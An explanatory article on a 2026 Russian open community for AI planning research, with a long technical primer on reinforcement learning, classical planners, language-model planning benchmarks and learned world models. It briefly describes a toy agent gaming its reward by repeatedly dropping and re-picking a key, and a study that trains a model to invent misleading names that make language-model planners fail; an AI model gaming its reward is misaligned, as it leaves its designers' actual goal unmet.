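# The open community for AI planning research announced by Vladislav Kurenkov and Russian colleagues in September 2026

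## The September 2026 announcement and the people behind it

In September 2026, Vladislav Kurenkov, a Russian machine-learning researcher, and a team of Russian scientists announced an open community for researchers who work on planning in artificial intelligence (AI). A planning system compares possible sequences of actions before it acts, as a chess program does when it looks several moves ahead. Kurenkov and his colleagues presented the community as an open alternative to the closed AI of large technology companies that keep the inner workings of their strongest models private.

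Web and news searches in English and Russian did not find the founding text. The exact date and place of the announcement, its wording about technology companies, and the community's name, founders, membership rules, governance, funding and first projects therefore remain undocumented, as does any activity up to December 2026. The lack of records is weak evidence about how active the community is, since research groups often organise in chat channels that search engines do not index.

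The missing wording matters because "open" could mean that anyone may join the community or that it releases its work, such as code and models, and a community can do either without the other. The contrast with closed companies suggests that Kurenkov and his colleagues at least partly meant the second, but that is an interpretation, and they may have promised less.

### Kurenkov, dunnolab and AIRI

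Kurenkov works on reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error to collect more reward. It is the only interest he lists on his profile at Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish models and datasets. The 2024 report of AIRI, a Russian research institute, lists him as head of its Adaptive Agents group. No later document confirms whether he still held that post when he announced the community.

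He also belongs to an organisation called dunnolab, which his profile listed in May 2026 with a link to its website. His Hugging Face profile had the same link in April 2025, so the dunnolab name is at least seventeen months older than the community.

In May 2026, dunnolab displayed seven projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most concern agents that learn to act, in simulated worlds or with robot bodies, but one is about the electrical forces between atoms. Several accompany papers at ICLR and ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. The collection includes the code for XLand-100B, a large dataset for training agents, which the computer science bibliography dblp credits to Alexander Nikulin, Ilya Zisman, Alexey Zemtsov, Viacheslav Sinii, Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov. So dunnolab hosts work that Kurenkov did with regular colleagues. No document supports the idea that dunnolab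 is the public name of the Adaptive Agents group, or that the same people were behind the September announcement, though both are plausible.

People around Kurenkov were releasing their work for free well before they had a community to promote. Alongside the GitHub projects, dunnolab had put at least two trained models on Hugging Face, Vintix and its successor Vintix II. This record makes the promise of openness more believable than it would be from newcomers. But this kind of openness requires fairly little sacrifice, because a research group gains citations and collaborators when it releases a model, whereas a company that sells access to its model would lose part of its income.

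Kurenkov led his group at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Moscow. AIRI says its mission is to create "universal artificial intelligence systems that solve real-world problems", and its scientists publish on subjects ranging from reinforcement learning to how crude oil and brine wet quartz. Its director general, Ivan Oseledets, is also dean of the AI faculty at Moscow State University.

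A few weeks after the launch, Oseledets made his own case for independence in an interview with Sklyuev (2026), *Иван Оселедец*, published in the partner section of the business daily Vedomosti. He argued that Russia has to master the technology of building models because access to ready-made foreign ones may disappear, and because using them does not teach anyone how to make the next one. He wanted Russian researchers to look for clever ways of getting results with fewer resources. By his rough estimate, the number of Russian specialists in the field has grown about tenfold since 2021. If he is right, a new community has many more potential members than it would have had five years earlier.

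Oseledets was answering a question about Russia's place in the global AI race. He fears dependence on foreigners, while the concern attributed to Kurenkov's team is secrecy in companies. A Chinese or American model that anyone can download meets the objection to secrecy, and nobody can take back a copy once it is on a Russian server. But it does not address Oseledets's second point, because owning a finished model is a poor substitute for knowing how to build one. Researchers who share their methods as well as their models would go some way towards meeting both concerns. Whether AIRI has any part in the community, as sponsor or host, is undocumented.

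### Agents, reward, policies and weights

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions, and its designers judge it by the results. For example, an agent might act in a small simulated room, a grid of squares with a key in one corner and a locked door in another. At each step it receives an observation, such as the contents of the squares around it, and picks one of five actions: move, turn, pick up, drop or open. The simulator then computes what happens and returns a new observation and a number called the reward. The designers might set the reward to 1 when the door opens and 0 at every other step.

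The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole attempt. Researchers usually shrink later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, and call the total the return:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, opening the door after five steps gives a return of about 0.59, and after ten steps about 0.35. A faster route therefore gives a higher return, even though no rule mentions speed.

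Designers need to choose the reward carefully because it is only a stand-in for what they want. If they add a small reward for picking up the key to help the agent, the agent may earn the most reward by dropping the key and picking it up again until time runs out, leaving the door locked.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn what it observes into an action. A programmer could write the policy for one small room by hand, but for anything much richer it is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions that takes in the observation and produces a probability for each possible action. The network's weights are the numbers it multiplies its inputs by and the numbers it adds, and changing them changes how the agent responds to the same observation. A small network may have thousands of weights and a large one hundreds of billions.

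Reinforcement learning is a way of finding good weights when nobody can tell the agent which action is right. The agent tries things, and a training program adjusts the weights so that whatever preceded a high return becomes more likely. In its simplest form the adjustment after each action is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ for the size of the adjustment. The term with $\nabla$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more probable. The return $G$ sets how far to move them.

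In an example with a single weight, the agent chooses only between left and right, starting at even odds. Right earns a reward of 1 and left earns nothing. With $\alpha = 1$ and the standard logistic formula for turning a weight into a probability, the first move to the right raises the probability of going right again from 0.50 to 0.62, and the second raises it to 0.71. A move to the left has a return of zero, so it leaves the probability unchanged.

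The room with the key is harder because its only reward comes at the end, and the formula makes every action on the way to the door more likely, including pointless turns. Useful actions become more likely than pointless ones only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the attempts that succeed. This is why reinforcement learning can take millions of attempts, most of which have to happen in simulation. Sharing a fast simulator for free is therefore valuable. One of dunnolab's projects, XLand-MiniGrid, provides grid worlds much like this room and runs them on JAX, a programming library that can do huge numbers of calculations in parallel on graphics chips.

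Once training ends, the weights usually stay fixed and can be stored in a file. Anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run the agent or train it further. A developer that publishes the file has released open weights, even if it doesn't publish the data or training code. A closed laboratory keeps the file private, so outsiders who want to use the model have to send requests to the laboratory's servers.

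Several dunnolab projects are about in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves while its network's weights stay fixed. The network receives a record of the agent's recent attempts along with the current observation, and it chooses better actions as the record grows.

### Which kind of planning

An agent can do all of this without planning in the sense given at the start. A trained policy may go straight from observation to action, much as a practised driver brakes without weighing the alternatives. There is no record of which kind of planning the community's founders meant, and the difference matters because researchers use the word loosely. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) uses "planner" for anything that chooses actions to serve an objective, given predictions of their results. This includes both search procedures that compare imagined futures and learned policies.

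Most of dunnolab's existing work is already close to planning in this broad sense, and the community could simply be a way to involve more people in research that Kurenkov and his colleagues were already doing. It is much less clear that the work fits the narrower sense, in which a system has to compare sequences of actions before it acts. None of the seven project descriptions on dunnolab's GitHub page in May 2026 mentions planning. If the founders meant the narrower sense, they were inviting other researchers into a subject that, judging by that page, was fairly new to the founders too.

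## What an AI planning system is

In the narrower sense, planning means choosing among sequences of actions by their predicted results. A planning system needs a model that predicts an action's results and a procedure that uses those predictions to compare sequences. A reactive agent uses neither, because its policy maps observations directly to actions.

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A pays a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while action B pays nothing now and 5 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that looks two steps ahead gives them these values:

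$$V(A) = 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1 \qquad V(B) = 0 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$$

The planner picks B. A greedy agent, which compares only the immediate rewards, picks A. The planner would too if it looked only one step ahead, but looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation. An agent with five possible actions, like the one in the room with the key, has 25 sequences of two actions to compare and almost ten million sequences of ten. Practical planners need a way to skip most of them.

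After enough reinforcement learning, a reactive policy will also pick B, so picking B doesn't prove that a system is planning. The two behave differently when the rewards change. If B's later reward drops from 5 to 1, B is worth only 0.9, and a planner whose model contains the new reward switches to A immediately. The trained policy keeps picking B until further training changes its weights.

"Planning system" can refer to several kinds of program, which differ mainly in where their predictions come from. Classical planners use rules that people wrote, other planners learn a model from data, and language-model agents use predictions that they write out as text.

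### Classical planners

In classical planning, the state of the world is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. The goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end. Researchers usually write this in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which many planners can read.

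The standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. As *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) explains, the hand can hold only one block at a time and cannot take a block that has another on top of it. The action of picking up a block $x$ from the table looks like this:

```
pick-up(x)
  preconditions:  x is on the table; nothing is on x; the hand is empty
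  effects:        the hand holds x; x is no longer on the table;
                  the hand is no longer empty
```

If blocks a, b and c all lie on the table and the goal is to have a on b, the hand can start by picking up any of the three. The shortest plan has two actions, picking up a and then stacking it on b.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, give a formal version. In slightly simplified notation, a plan $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from a starting state $s_0$ is valid when

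$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t) \ \text{ exists for every } t, \ \text{ and } s_T \text{ satisfies the goal}$$

where $f$ gives the next state and has no value if a precondition fails. A program can check this one action at a time, so nobody has to judge a plan by how sensible it looks.

The simplest planner tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on. Given enough time and memory it finds a shortest plan, but it runs out of one or the other on larger problems. Better planners estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first. A common way to get an estimate is to pretend that actions never make any fact false. In Blocksworld, the hand would still count as empty after picking up a block, so it could pick up another, which makes the problem much easier. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard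 for LLMs*, found that an estimate of this kind accurately ranked puzzles by the length of their shortest plan, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three sets of puzzles. A neural network they designed for the same job reached only 0.40. The estimate needs no training because the hand-written rules already contain the information.

However, somebody has to write those rules. This is practical for a problem like moving parcels between cities by lorry, but nobody can list in advance every relevant fact about a kitchen that a robot sees through a camera.

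### Planners with a learned world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. It does the job of the hand-written rules, but developers train it on records of what happened when agents acted in the past. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, defines it as

$$\mathcal{W} = (\hat{T}, \hat{R}, \hat{G})$$

Here $\hat{T}$ predicts the next observation from earlier observations and actions, and $\hat{R}$ predicts the reward. The last part, $\hat{G}$, generates realistic tasks and starting situations and is unrelated to the return $G$. With $\hat{T}$ and $\hat{R}$, a planner can work out the values of A and B without trying either. A robot's world model might consist of one network that predicts the video its camera would record after a given movement and another that estimates whether the predicted video shows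 success.

An agent can also practise in a world model, which is a large part of Yang's case for building one. Trial and error is slow and expensive when each action means moving a real robot or running an experiment for months. An agent that practises in the model may still learn a policy that reacts immediately, so training in a world model does not by itself make an agent a planner.

Researchers do not agree on what "world model" means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines it as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, built with finite computing resources. The team notes that some researchers value such a model mainly for how well it represents the present, and others for how well it predicts the future. Even good predictions can be unsuitable for planning. For example, a video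 generator may produce realistic scenes but lose track of hidden objects or get the consequences of an action wrong.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li sorts world models into renderers, which produce images; simulators, which predict how states change; and planners, which propose actions. Her use of "planner" is also broad and includes reactive policies.

The idea is much older than the current interest in it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds, where they can try out actions safely. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from the early 1990s, combined real experience, a learned model, planning and action in a single loop.

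### Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to a program that describes the situation to the model, carries out the actions it writes and returns the results as text. Some agents write a complete plan first and revise it when a checker reports an error. Others follow a pattern called ReAct, in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning, names one action, receives the result and repeats.

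The approach is convenient because nobody has to write rules in PDDL or collect data for a new world model. But the agent's predictions are only sentences, which may be wrong about the world and may have no influence on the action that follows.

Some planning researchers prefer not to use a language model for the planning itself. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift towards using language models to generate planners, which can then run with little further use of a language model.

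### The dispute over whether language models plan

The best-known doubts have come from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. It released *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests based on problems from international planning competitions, and kept running new models on it. The most widely used part has 600 Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 actions to solve. A disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, replaces the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words but leaves the puzzles otherwise identical, so the change makes no difference to a classical planner.

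Disguising the names in the puzzles made language models far less successful. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the plain puzzles, while no ordinary model reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised puzzles even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. The group concluded that these models worked by "approximate retrieval", putting together text that resembled plans in their training data. Renaming the actions should not affect a system that works out their consequences. The group proposed letting a language model suggest plans and having a reliable checker reject the bad ones.

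In the same paper, Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before answering. It solved 97.8% of the plain puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised ones, or 37.3% when the names were random strings. On 110 larger puzzles that needed at least 20 actions, it solved 23.6%. It correctly identified only 27 of 100 impossible puzzles and wrote full plans for 54 of them. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 original puzzles in about a quarter of a second each. The researchers accepted that o1 was a huge improvement but did not think it was robust.

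Later models have overturned much of this. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains to compare language models with classical planners. Some tasks were far harder than PlanBench's, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings and ran the language models again.

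| System | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks. Its written reasoning often identified four of the domains from their structure, so memorised material may have helped there. In the four domains it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total, which is hard to reconcile with the retrieval argument. If planning means producing valid plans for unfamiliar problems, the best language models can plan. They are far less efficient than classical planners, which often need only seconds on one processor core, and their performance varies by domain. In a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved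 16 of 45 tasks and LAMA solved 34.

Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld puzzles in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026). The model found the shortest possible plans for some puzzles with more than 100 blocks to retrieve and stack, whereas LAMA had difficulty at about 25. A classical planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the puzzles, though it had only 60 seconds for each. The abstract's claim that the language models track the optimum with "near-perfect precision" is too strong, because Gemini found a shortest plan for only 21% of the puzzles in this set and a valid one for about 58%.

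These puzzles also have a simple recipe. Move whatever is on top of each needed block to the table, then stack the needed blocks in order. If $n$ blocks have to end up in one tower and block $i$ starts with $d_i$ others on top of it, the shortest plan has

$$2(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n) + 2(n-1)$$

actions, and anyone who follows the recipe will find it without comparing alternatives. When Bohnet and colleagues put two needed blocks in each starting tower, so that the recipe was no longer enough, Gemini's success rate stayed about the same but the share of shortest plans fell from 21% to 10%. It looks as though the model had mastered a method for this sort of puzzle and had more trouble when the method stopped being optimal.

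The problem with names has not entirely gone away either. In Debnath and colleagues' experiment, renaming only the facts in Blocksworld cut the share of valid plans from 67.5% to 40%. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026) describes training a small language model to invent misleading names, rewarding it when another model's plan failed. In one type of task, much like the room with the key, the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1 solved 83% of these tasks with the original names, 73% with random English words and 14% with the misleading names. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 93% with the original names to 16% with the misleading ones.

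When Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the misleading names meant, it got most of them right and then planned well using its own translation. The difficulty seems to be interpreting the names and planning at the same time. Both models date from 2025 and are weaker planners than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the result is weak evidence of how much misleading names would impair the best models' planning.

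It is less clear whether language models have become good at recognising unreachable goals. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four older, non-reasoning models a set of tasks that included ten impossible ones. The models recognised the impossibility in 32 of 360 attempts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They analysed how open models with up to 27 billion weights answered 1,040 planning questions, and found that judging whether an action is possible and what it changes is a separate ability from judging what can be reached at all. Larger models and longer reasoning did better on the first but hardly better on the second. In the statistical model that fitted best, strength in one ability could not make up for weakness in the other. Neither study included a model as strong as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

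The older models were also weak at acting step by step. GPT-4o, the best of them, solved 77.5% of the tasks that had a solution when it wrote a whole plan in advance, but 40% when it acted through tools, where one impossible action ended the attempt. Acting should have been no harder, since an agent can write the plan first and then carry it out. Instead, the agents took one action after another and checked the current state before only 7.3% of them.

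### Hard cases

A reasoning model may write that if it makes one move the opponent will make another, and then choose a different move. This looks like comparing sequences of actions. If the written predictions determine the choice, the model and its text together fit the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper from Kambhampati's group, warns against assuming that the predictions have this role. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives an example from a model that had learned noughts and crosses. When the board held one O and six empty squares, the model's text counted two Os and one empty square, yet its move was optimal. The move can hardly have come from that description, though good moves are fairly easy to find by luck in such a small game.

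The evidence from training is also mixed. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that longer reasoning is associated with better results on some tests, but also that training on invalid reasoning can improve a model's performance. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) used mazes to study the question more cleanly. It trained small models on the step-by-step records of A*, a classical search algorithm, so that a program could check each written step. Researchers could test any reasoning model directly by changing one predicted result halfway through its text and seeing whether the model's choice changes.

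Even when reasoning guides the answer, it may not involve comparing plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often chose to put every block on the table and then build the goal arrangement. This method works reliably without comparing it to any other plan. Prompting a model for alternatives does not necessarily help. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested Tree of Thoughts, a method in which the model proposes several continuations, scores them and keeps the best two. It used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the success rate of three of the four models.

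A chess network that goes straight from a position to a move raises the same problem without any text. If its developers trained it on millions of moves chosen by a search program, it may play very well, but the searching happened earlier, in the other program. By the definition, the network is a reactive policy unless it has learned to do something like a comparison internally. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that researchers have taken this possibility seriously enough to probe networks that play chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban for traces of future moves.

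Agents that adapt from their history, as in-context reinforcement learning agents do, are harder to classify. If such an agent has already tried both A and B, it can pick B without predicting anything, because B earned more reward. But a network could also use its history to learn how its surroundings behave, and then predict the result of a sequence of actions it has never tried. Researchers could test this by letting the agent find the key in one attempt and the locked door in another, and seeing whether it goes directly from the key to the door on the next attempt. Success would be good evidence of prediction, but not proof that the agent had compared several routes.

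### Judging by behaviour and by what happens inside

Most of the tests above use behavioural criteria. Researchers ask whether a system's plans are valid, whether they remain valid under new names, and whether the system can tell when no plan exists. Nainani and colleagues propose an internal criterion for language models, treating each token as a step. They say a model is planning for a later word if two conditions hold:

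- Some feature inside the network already points to the later word while the model is choosing an earlier one.
- Suppressing that feature changes the next word and at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output.

They applied it to a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began the second line. It normally ended with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the features for that word, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Google's small Gemma-2-2B also completed the rhyme, with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but Nainani and colleagues found no plan inside it, since the features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word.

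Both models succeeded at the same task, so both count as planning by the behavioural criterion, but only Claude does by the internal one. The classical planner that ran out of time in Bohnet and colleagues' experiment meets only the internal criterion, since it does nothing but compare sequences of actions, yet it produced no plans.

Neither criterion matches the definition exactly. A valid plan can come from following a recipe, and a network can work toward a particular word without considering any others. Claude's two candidate rhymes come closer to a comparison. Valid plans are enough for a company that wants its parcels delivered, but finding out whether a system plans in the narrower sense requires knowing how it reaches its choices.

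That is much easier when the system is open. With a classical planner, researchers can read the code. Nainani and colleagues could examine Gemma because Google publishes its weights. Valmeekam and colleagues could only guess how o1 worked, because OpenAI hid its reasoning and its design. Researchers could in principle run similar tests on Dunnolab's released models, which would help show whether the group's adaptive agents already do some planning of their own.

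## How planning with a learned world model works

Push-T is a standard test of planning with a learned world model. A simulated pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a target position, and the planning system receives only a picture of the current table and one of the finished arrangement. The world model has to learn from recordings how the block turns when the pusher touches one corner.

### From a picture to an action

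The system goes through the same steps for every decision:

1. A neural network called the encoder turns the current picture into a list of numbers, the latent state.
2. The world model takes a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the latent state after each one, using every prediction as the starting point for the next. Researchers call this chain of predictions a rollout.
3. A scoring rule turns the rollout into a single number.
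4. A search method uses the scores to propose better sequences, and repeats steps 2 and 3 with them for a fixed number of rounds.
5. The agent carries out the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence.
6. It takes a new picture and starts again.

A model that plans with latent states doesn't have to predict every pixel of future pictures. As Zhu (2026) explains in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the latent state only has to keep the information that good decisions depend on. But if the model is trained only to predict accurately, its encoder can learn to turn every picture into the same list of numbers, which makes the next state perfectly predictable but useless for choosing actions. LeWorldModel, a small world model from 2026 that many of the experiments below use, prevents this by forcing its latent states to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

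When the world model also predicts rewards, the usual score for a sequence of $H$ actions is

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r(\hat z_k, a_k) \;+\; \gamma^H\, \hat V(\hat z_H)$$

Here $a_k$ is the action $k$ steps from now, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps the model predicts. The latent state $\hat z_0$ is the encoded current picture, and each later $\hat z_k$ is the predicted latent state after $k$ actions. The function $\hat r$ gives the predicted reward for taking an action in a state, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The last term, $\hat V$, is a learned estimate of the return the agent can collect after the prediction stops.

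In the earlier example, a planner that looked only one step ahead picked action A, which gives a reward of 1 now, over action B, which gives a reward of 5 at the next step. With an accurate $\hat V$, it picks B, because the estimated value of the state after B includes the 5. A good value estimate therefore lets a planner with a short horizon take distant rewards into account.

Many recent systems learn from recordings that contain no rewards. They encode the picture of the goal as $z_g$ and choose the sequence whose last predicted state is closest to it, which means minimising

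$$C(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$$

This is convenient because one model can be used for any goal that someone can supply a picture of. But it also replaces $\hat V$ with plain distance, which causes a lot of problems.

### The cross-entropy method

An agent that chooses among five actions has a finite number of sequences to compare, but a robot that can push with any force in any direction has infinitely many, so its planner has to sample. The cross-entropy method, a common way to do this, draws a batch of random action sequences from a normal distribution, scores each with the world model and keeps the best few. It then draws the next batch from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of those few.

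Suppose a plan consists of one number, the force of a single push, and the best force is 5. The first six samples are −4, −1, 2, 3, 6 and 9. According to the world model, 3 and 6 bring the block closest to its target, so the method keeps those two. Their mean is 4.5 and their standard deviation is 1.5, so most of the next samples will fall between 3 and 6. After a few more rounds, the samples are close to 5.

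*Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (Sakib, Chowdhury et al., 2026) gives LeWorldModel's usual settings as 300 sequences per round, of which the method keeps 30, for 30 rounds, or 9,000 rollouts per decision. The method can only refine what it samples. If the way to a goal leads through a narrow door and no sequence in the early rounds goes through it, the samples may cluster around a plan that pushes the agent against the wall.

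The main alternative is gradient descent. Because the world model is a neural network, software can calculate how a small change to each action would change the score and adjust the whole sequence to improve that score.

### Why replanning helps

Model predictive control means planning several steps ahead, taking only the first step, and then planning again from a new observation. It is older than learned world models. Jacques Richalet and colleagues published an early version for industrial control in 1978.

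Observing the result of each move helps when the model is slightly wrong. Suppose the model predicts that each command moves a robot forward by 1 metre, when it really moves 0.95. If the agent plans 20 moves and carries them out without checking its position, it expects to be at 20 metres but is at 19. If it checks after each move, every new prediction starts from the true position, so the errors don't add up and each prediction is off by only about 0.05 metres. After 20 moves the agent observes that it is a metre short, so it moves once more and ends up 0.05 metres from the target.

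A neural network's errors can grow faster than this, because each wrong prediction becomes the input for the next one. But replanning after every action takes a lot of computation, so many systems carry out several actions before replanning. LeWorldModel's standard planner carries out all 25 small steps of its plan.

Replanning helps less in practice than the arithmetic suggests. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) had a simulated robot arm attempt 16 tasks, such as moving objects. For distant goals, plans carried out without new observations succeeded in 23% of attempts, and replanning with model predictive control raised this to 30%. Most of the failures must therefore have had a cause other than the accumulation of small errors.

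### MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC2

Modern planning with learned world models goes back to PlaNet (2019), which learned latent states from images and used the cross-entropy method to search for actions.

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed the rules of a game to work out what each move would lead to, but MuZero learns a model instead. As Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *World Models*, this model predicts only what planning needs, such as rewards and the value of a position, without having to reproduce the picture of the board. MuZero then searches a tree of possible moves, focusing on the promising branches.

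Dreamer, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its world model only to train a policy, which improves by reinforcement learning in predicted futures. When acting, the policy maps the latent state directly to an action, so a trained Dreamer agent is reactive.

TD-MPC2, by Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang, is closest to the formula above. It samples action sequences, adds up their predicted rewards over a short horizon and uses a learned value to estimate the rewards after that, then acts and plans again.

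All three learn from rewards, but the planners researchers studied most closely in 2026, including LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM, learn from recordings without rewards and plan toward an image of the goal. These planners have made one weakness much easier to see.

### Accurate predictions and poor plans

In a test called TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door to reach a point in the next room. If the goal is just behind the wall, the agent's current image may look almost the same as the goal image, even though the agent has to move away from the goal first to get there. A planner that minimises the distance between latent states can easily leave the agent standing at the wall, even if the model predicts every movement correctly.

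Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, proved that perfect prediction does not rule this out. A simplified version of their argument uses two numbers per latent state. Suppose the agent is at $(0, 0)$, goal 1 is at $(1, 0)$ and goal 2 is at $(0, 2)$, so goal 1 is closer. Multiplying the first number of every latent state by 3 and adjusting the predictor to match leaves the predictions exactly as accurate, but it moves goal 1 to $(3, 0)$, so goal 2 is now closer. Training for prediction does not favor either version.

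*Predictive but Not Plannable* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified two mismatches between how developers train learned world models and how planners use them. Training usually rewards accurate predictions over short spans, while planning depends on long chains of predictions. Training also does not teach the model how many steps separate two states. To address both problems, the paper's method, RC-aux, trains LeWorldModel on longer chains and adds a small network that estimates whether an agent can get from one state to another within a given number of steps.

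The recordings supply the training examples for this second network. If two pictures are 8 steps apart in a recording, the training answer is yes for a budget of 10 steps and no for a budget of 5. Some of the negative answers will be wrong, because the agent may have taken a detour. During planning, sequences score better if they pass through states from which the goal looks reachable in the remaining steps.

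The table compares RC-aux with a LeWorldModel given extra ordinary training. DINO-WM, which relies on a large image encoder trained on outside data, is included as background.

| Task | LeWorldModel, extra training | RC-aux | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 88.8% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 82.8% | 87.2% | 79.0% |
| Push-T | 91.2% | 90.8% | 74.0% |
| Wall (getting round an obstacle) | 52.8% | 83.6% | 96.0% |
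| Cube (moving a cube with a robot arm) | 72.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |

The large gain is on Wall, where straight-line distance is most misleading. Better prediction contributed to it, since training on longer chains alone raised success from 52.8% to 69.6%. The gains on Reacher and Cube are smaller than the variation between groups of test episodes, so they may be due to chance. DINO-WM still did better than RC-aux on three of the five tasks, but it is much slower. On Push-T it took 4.5 seconds to score 512 candidate sequences, while RC-aux scored 1,024 in 0.035 seconds.

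Other experiments separate prediction from scoring more clearly. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained versions of LeWorldModel on TwoRoom whose one-step prediction errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The least accurate version was by far the best at reaching distant goals, and the other two did worse than random actions. Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error would have been a mistake here, but a result from one task and one type of planner doesn't show that inaccuracy helps. Success fell from 94% for goals 25 steps away to 26% for goals 100 steps away, and a follow-up, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026), traced this drop to the planner's scoring rule.

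Alrasheed and colleagues eliminated prediction errors by giving the planner the real simulator as its model. The planner predicted five steps ahead and scored sequences by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from their targets. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was 20 steps away, about the same as the learned model's 40%. Many useful movements, such as reaching around an object before grasping it, first increase the distance to the target. The planner will undervalue such a movement if its predictions end before the movement starts to reduce that distance.

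### Distant goals

In the same experiments, making the predictor 81 times larger did not extend the distance over which it could guide the robot. Predicting all the way to the goal raised success on distant goals to 47%, and giving the planner intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. But long predictions take a lot of computation, and a robot with a new task usually has no expert demonstration to follow.

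Sakib and colleagues found a way to get intermediate targets from recordings developers already have. They first measured how quickly the usefulness of latent distance falls off with distance from the goal. In a maze, they took pairs of neighbouring states and checked whether latent distance favoured the one closer to the goal. It nearly always did right next to the goal, but six moves away it was right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing raw pixels was no worse than using V-JEPA 2, a strong video encoder, so a better encoder of the same type is unlikely to solve the problem.

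Their planner, Graph Anchors, builds a network by linking recorded pictures that follow each other in a recording and nearly identical pictures from different recordings. It finds the shortest path through the network to the goal, and in mazes it aims for a picture six moves along that path. With the same world model and search method, success rose from 13% to 85% on maze goals 200 steps away and from 5% to 71% on Push-T goals 150 steps away.

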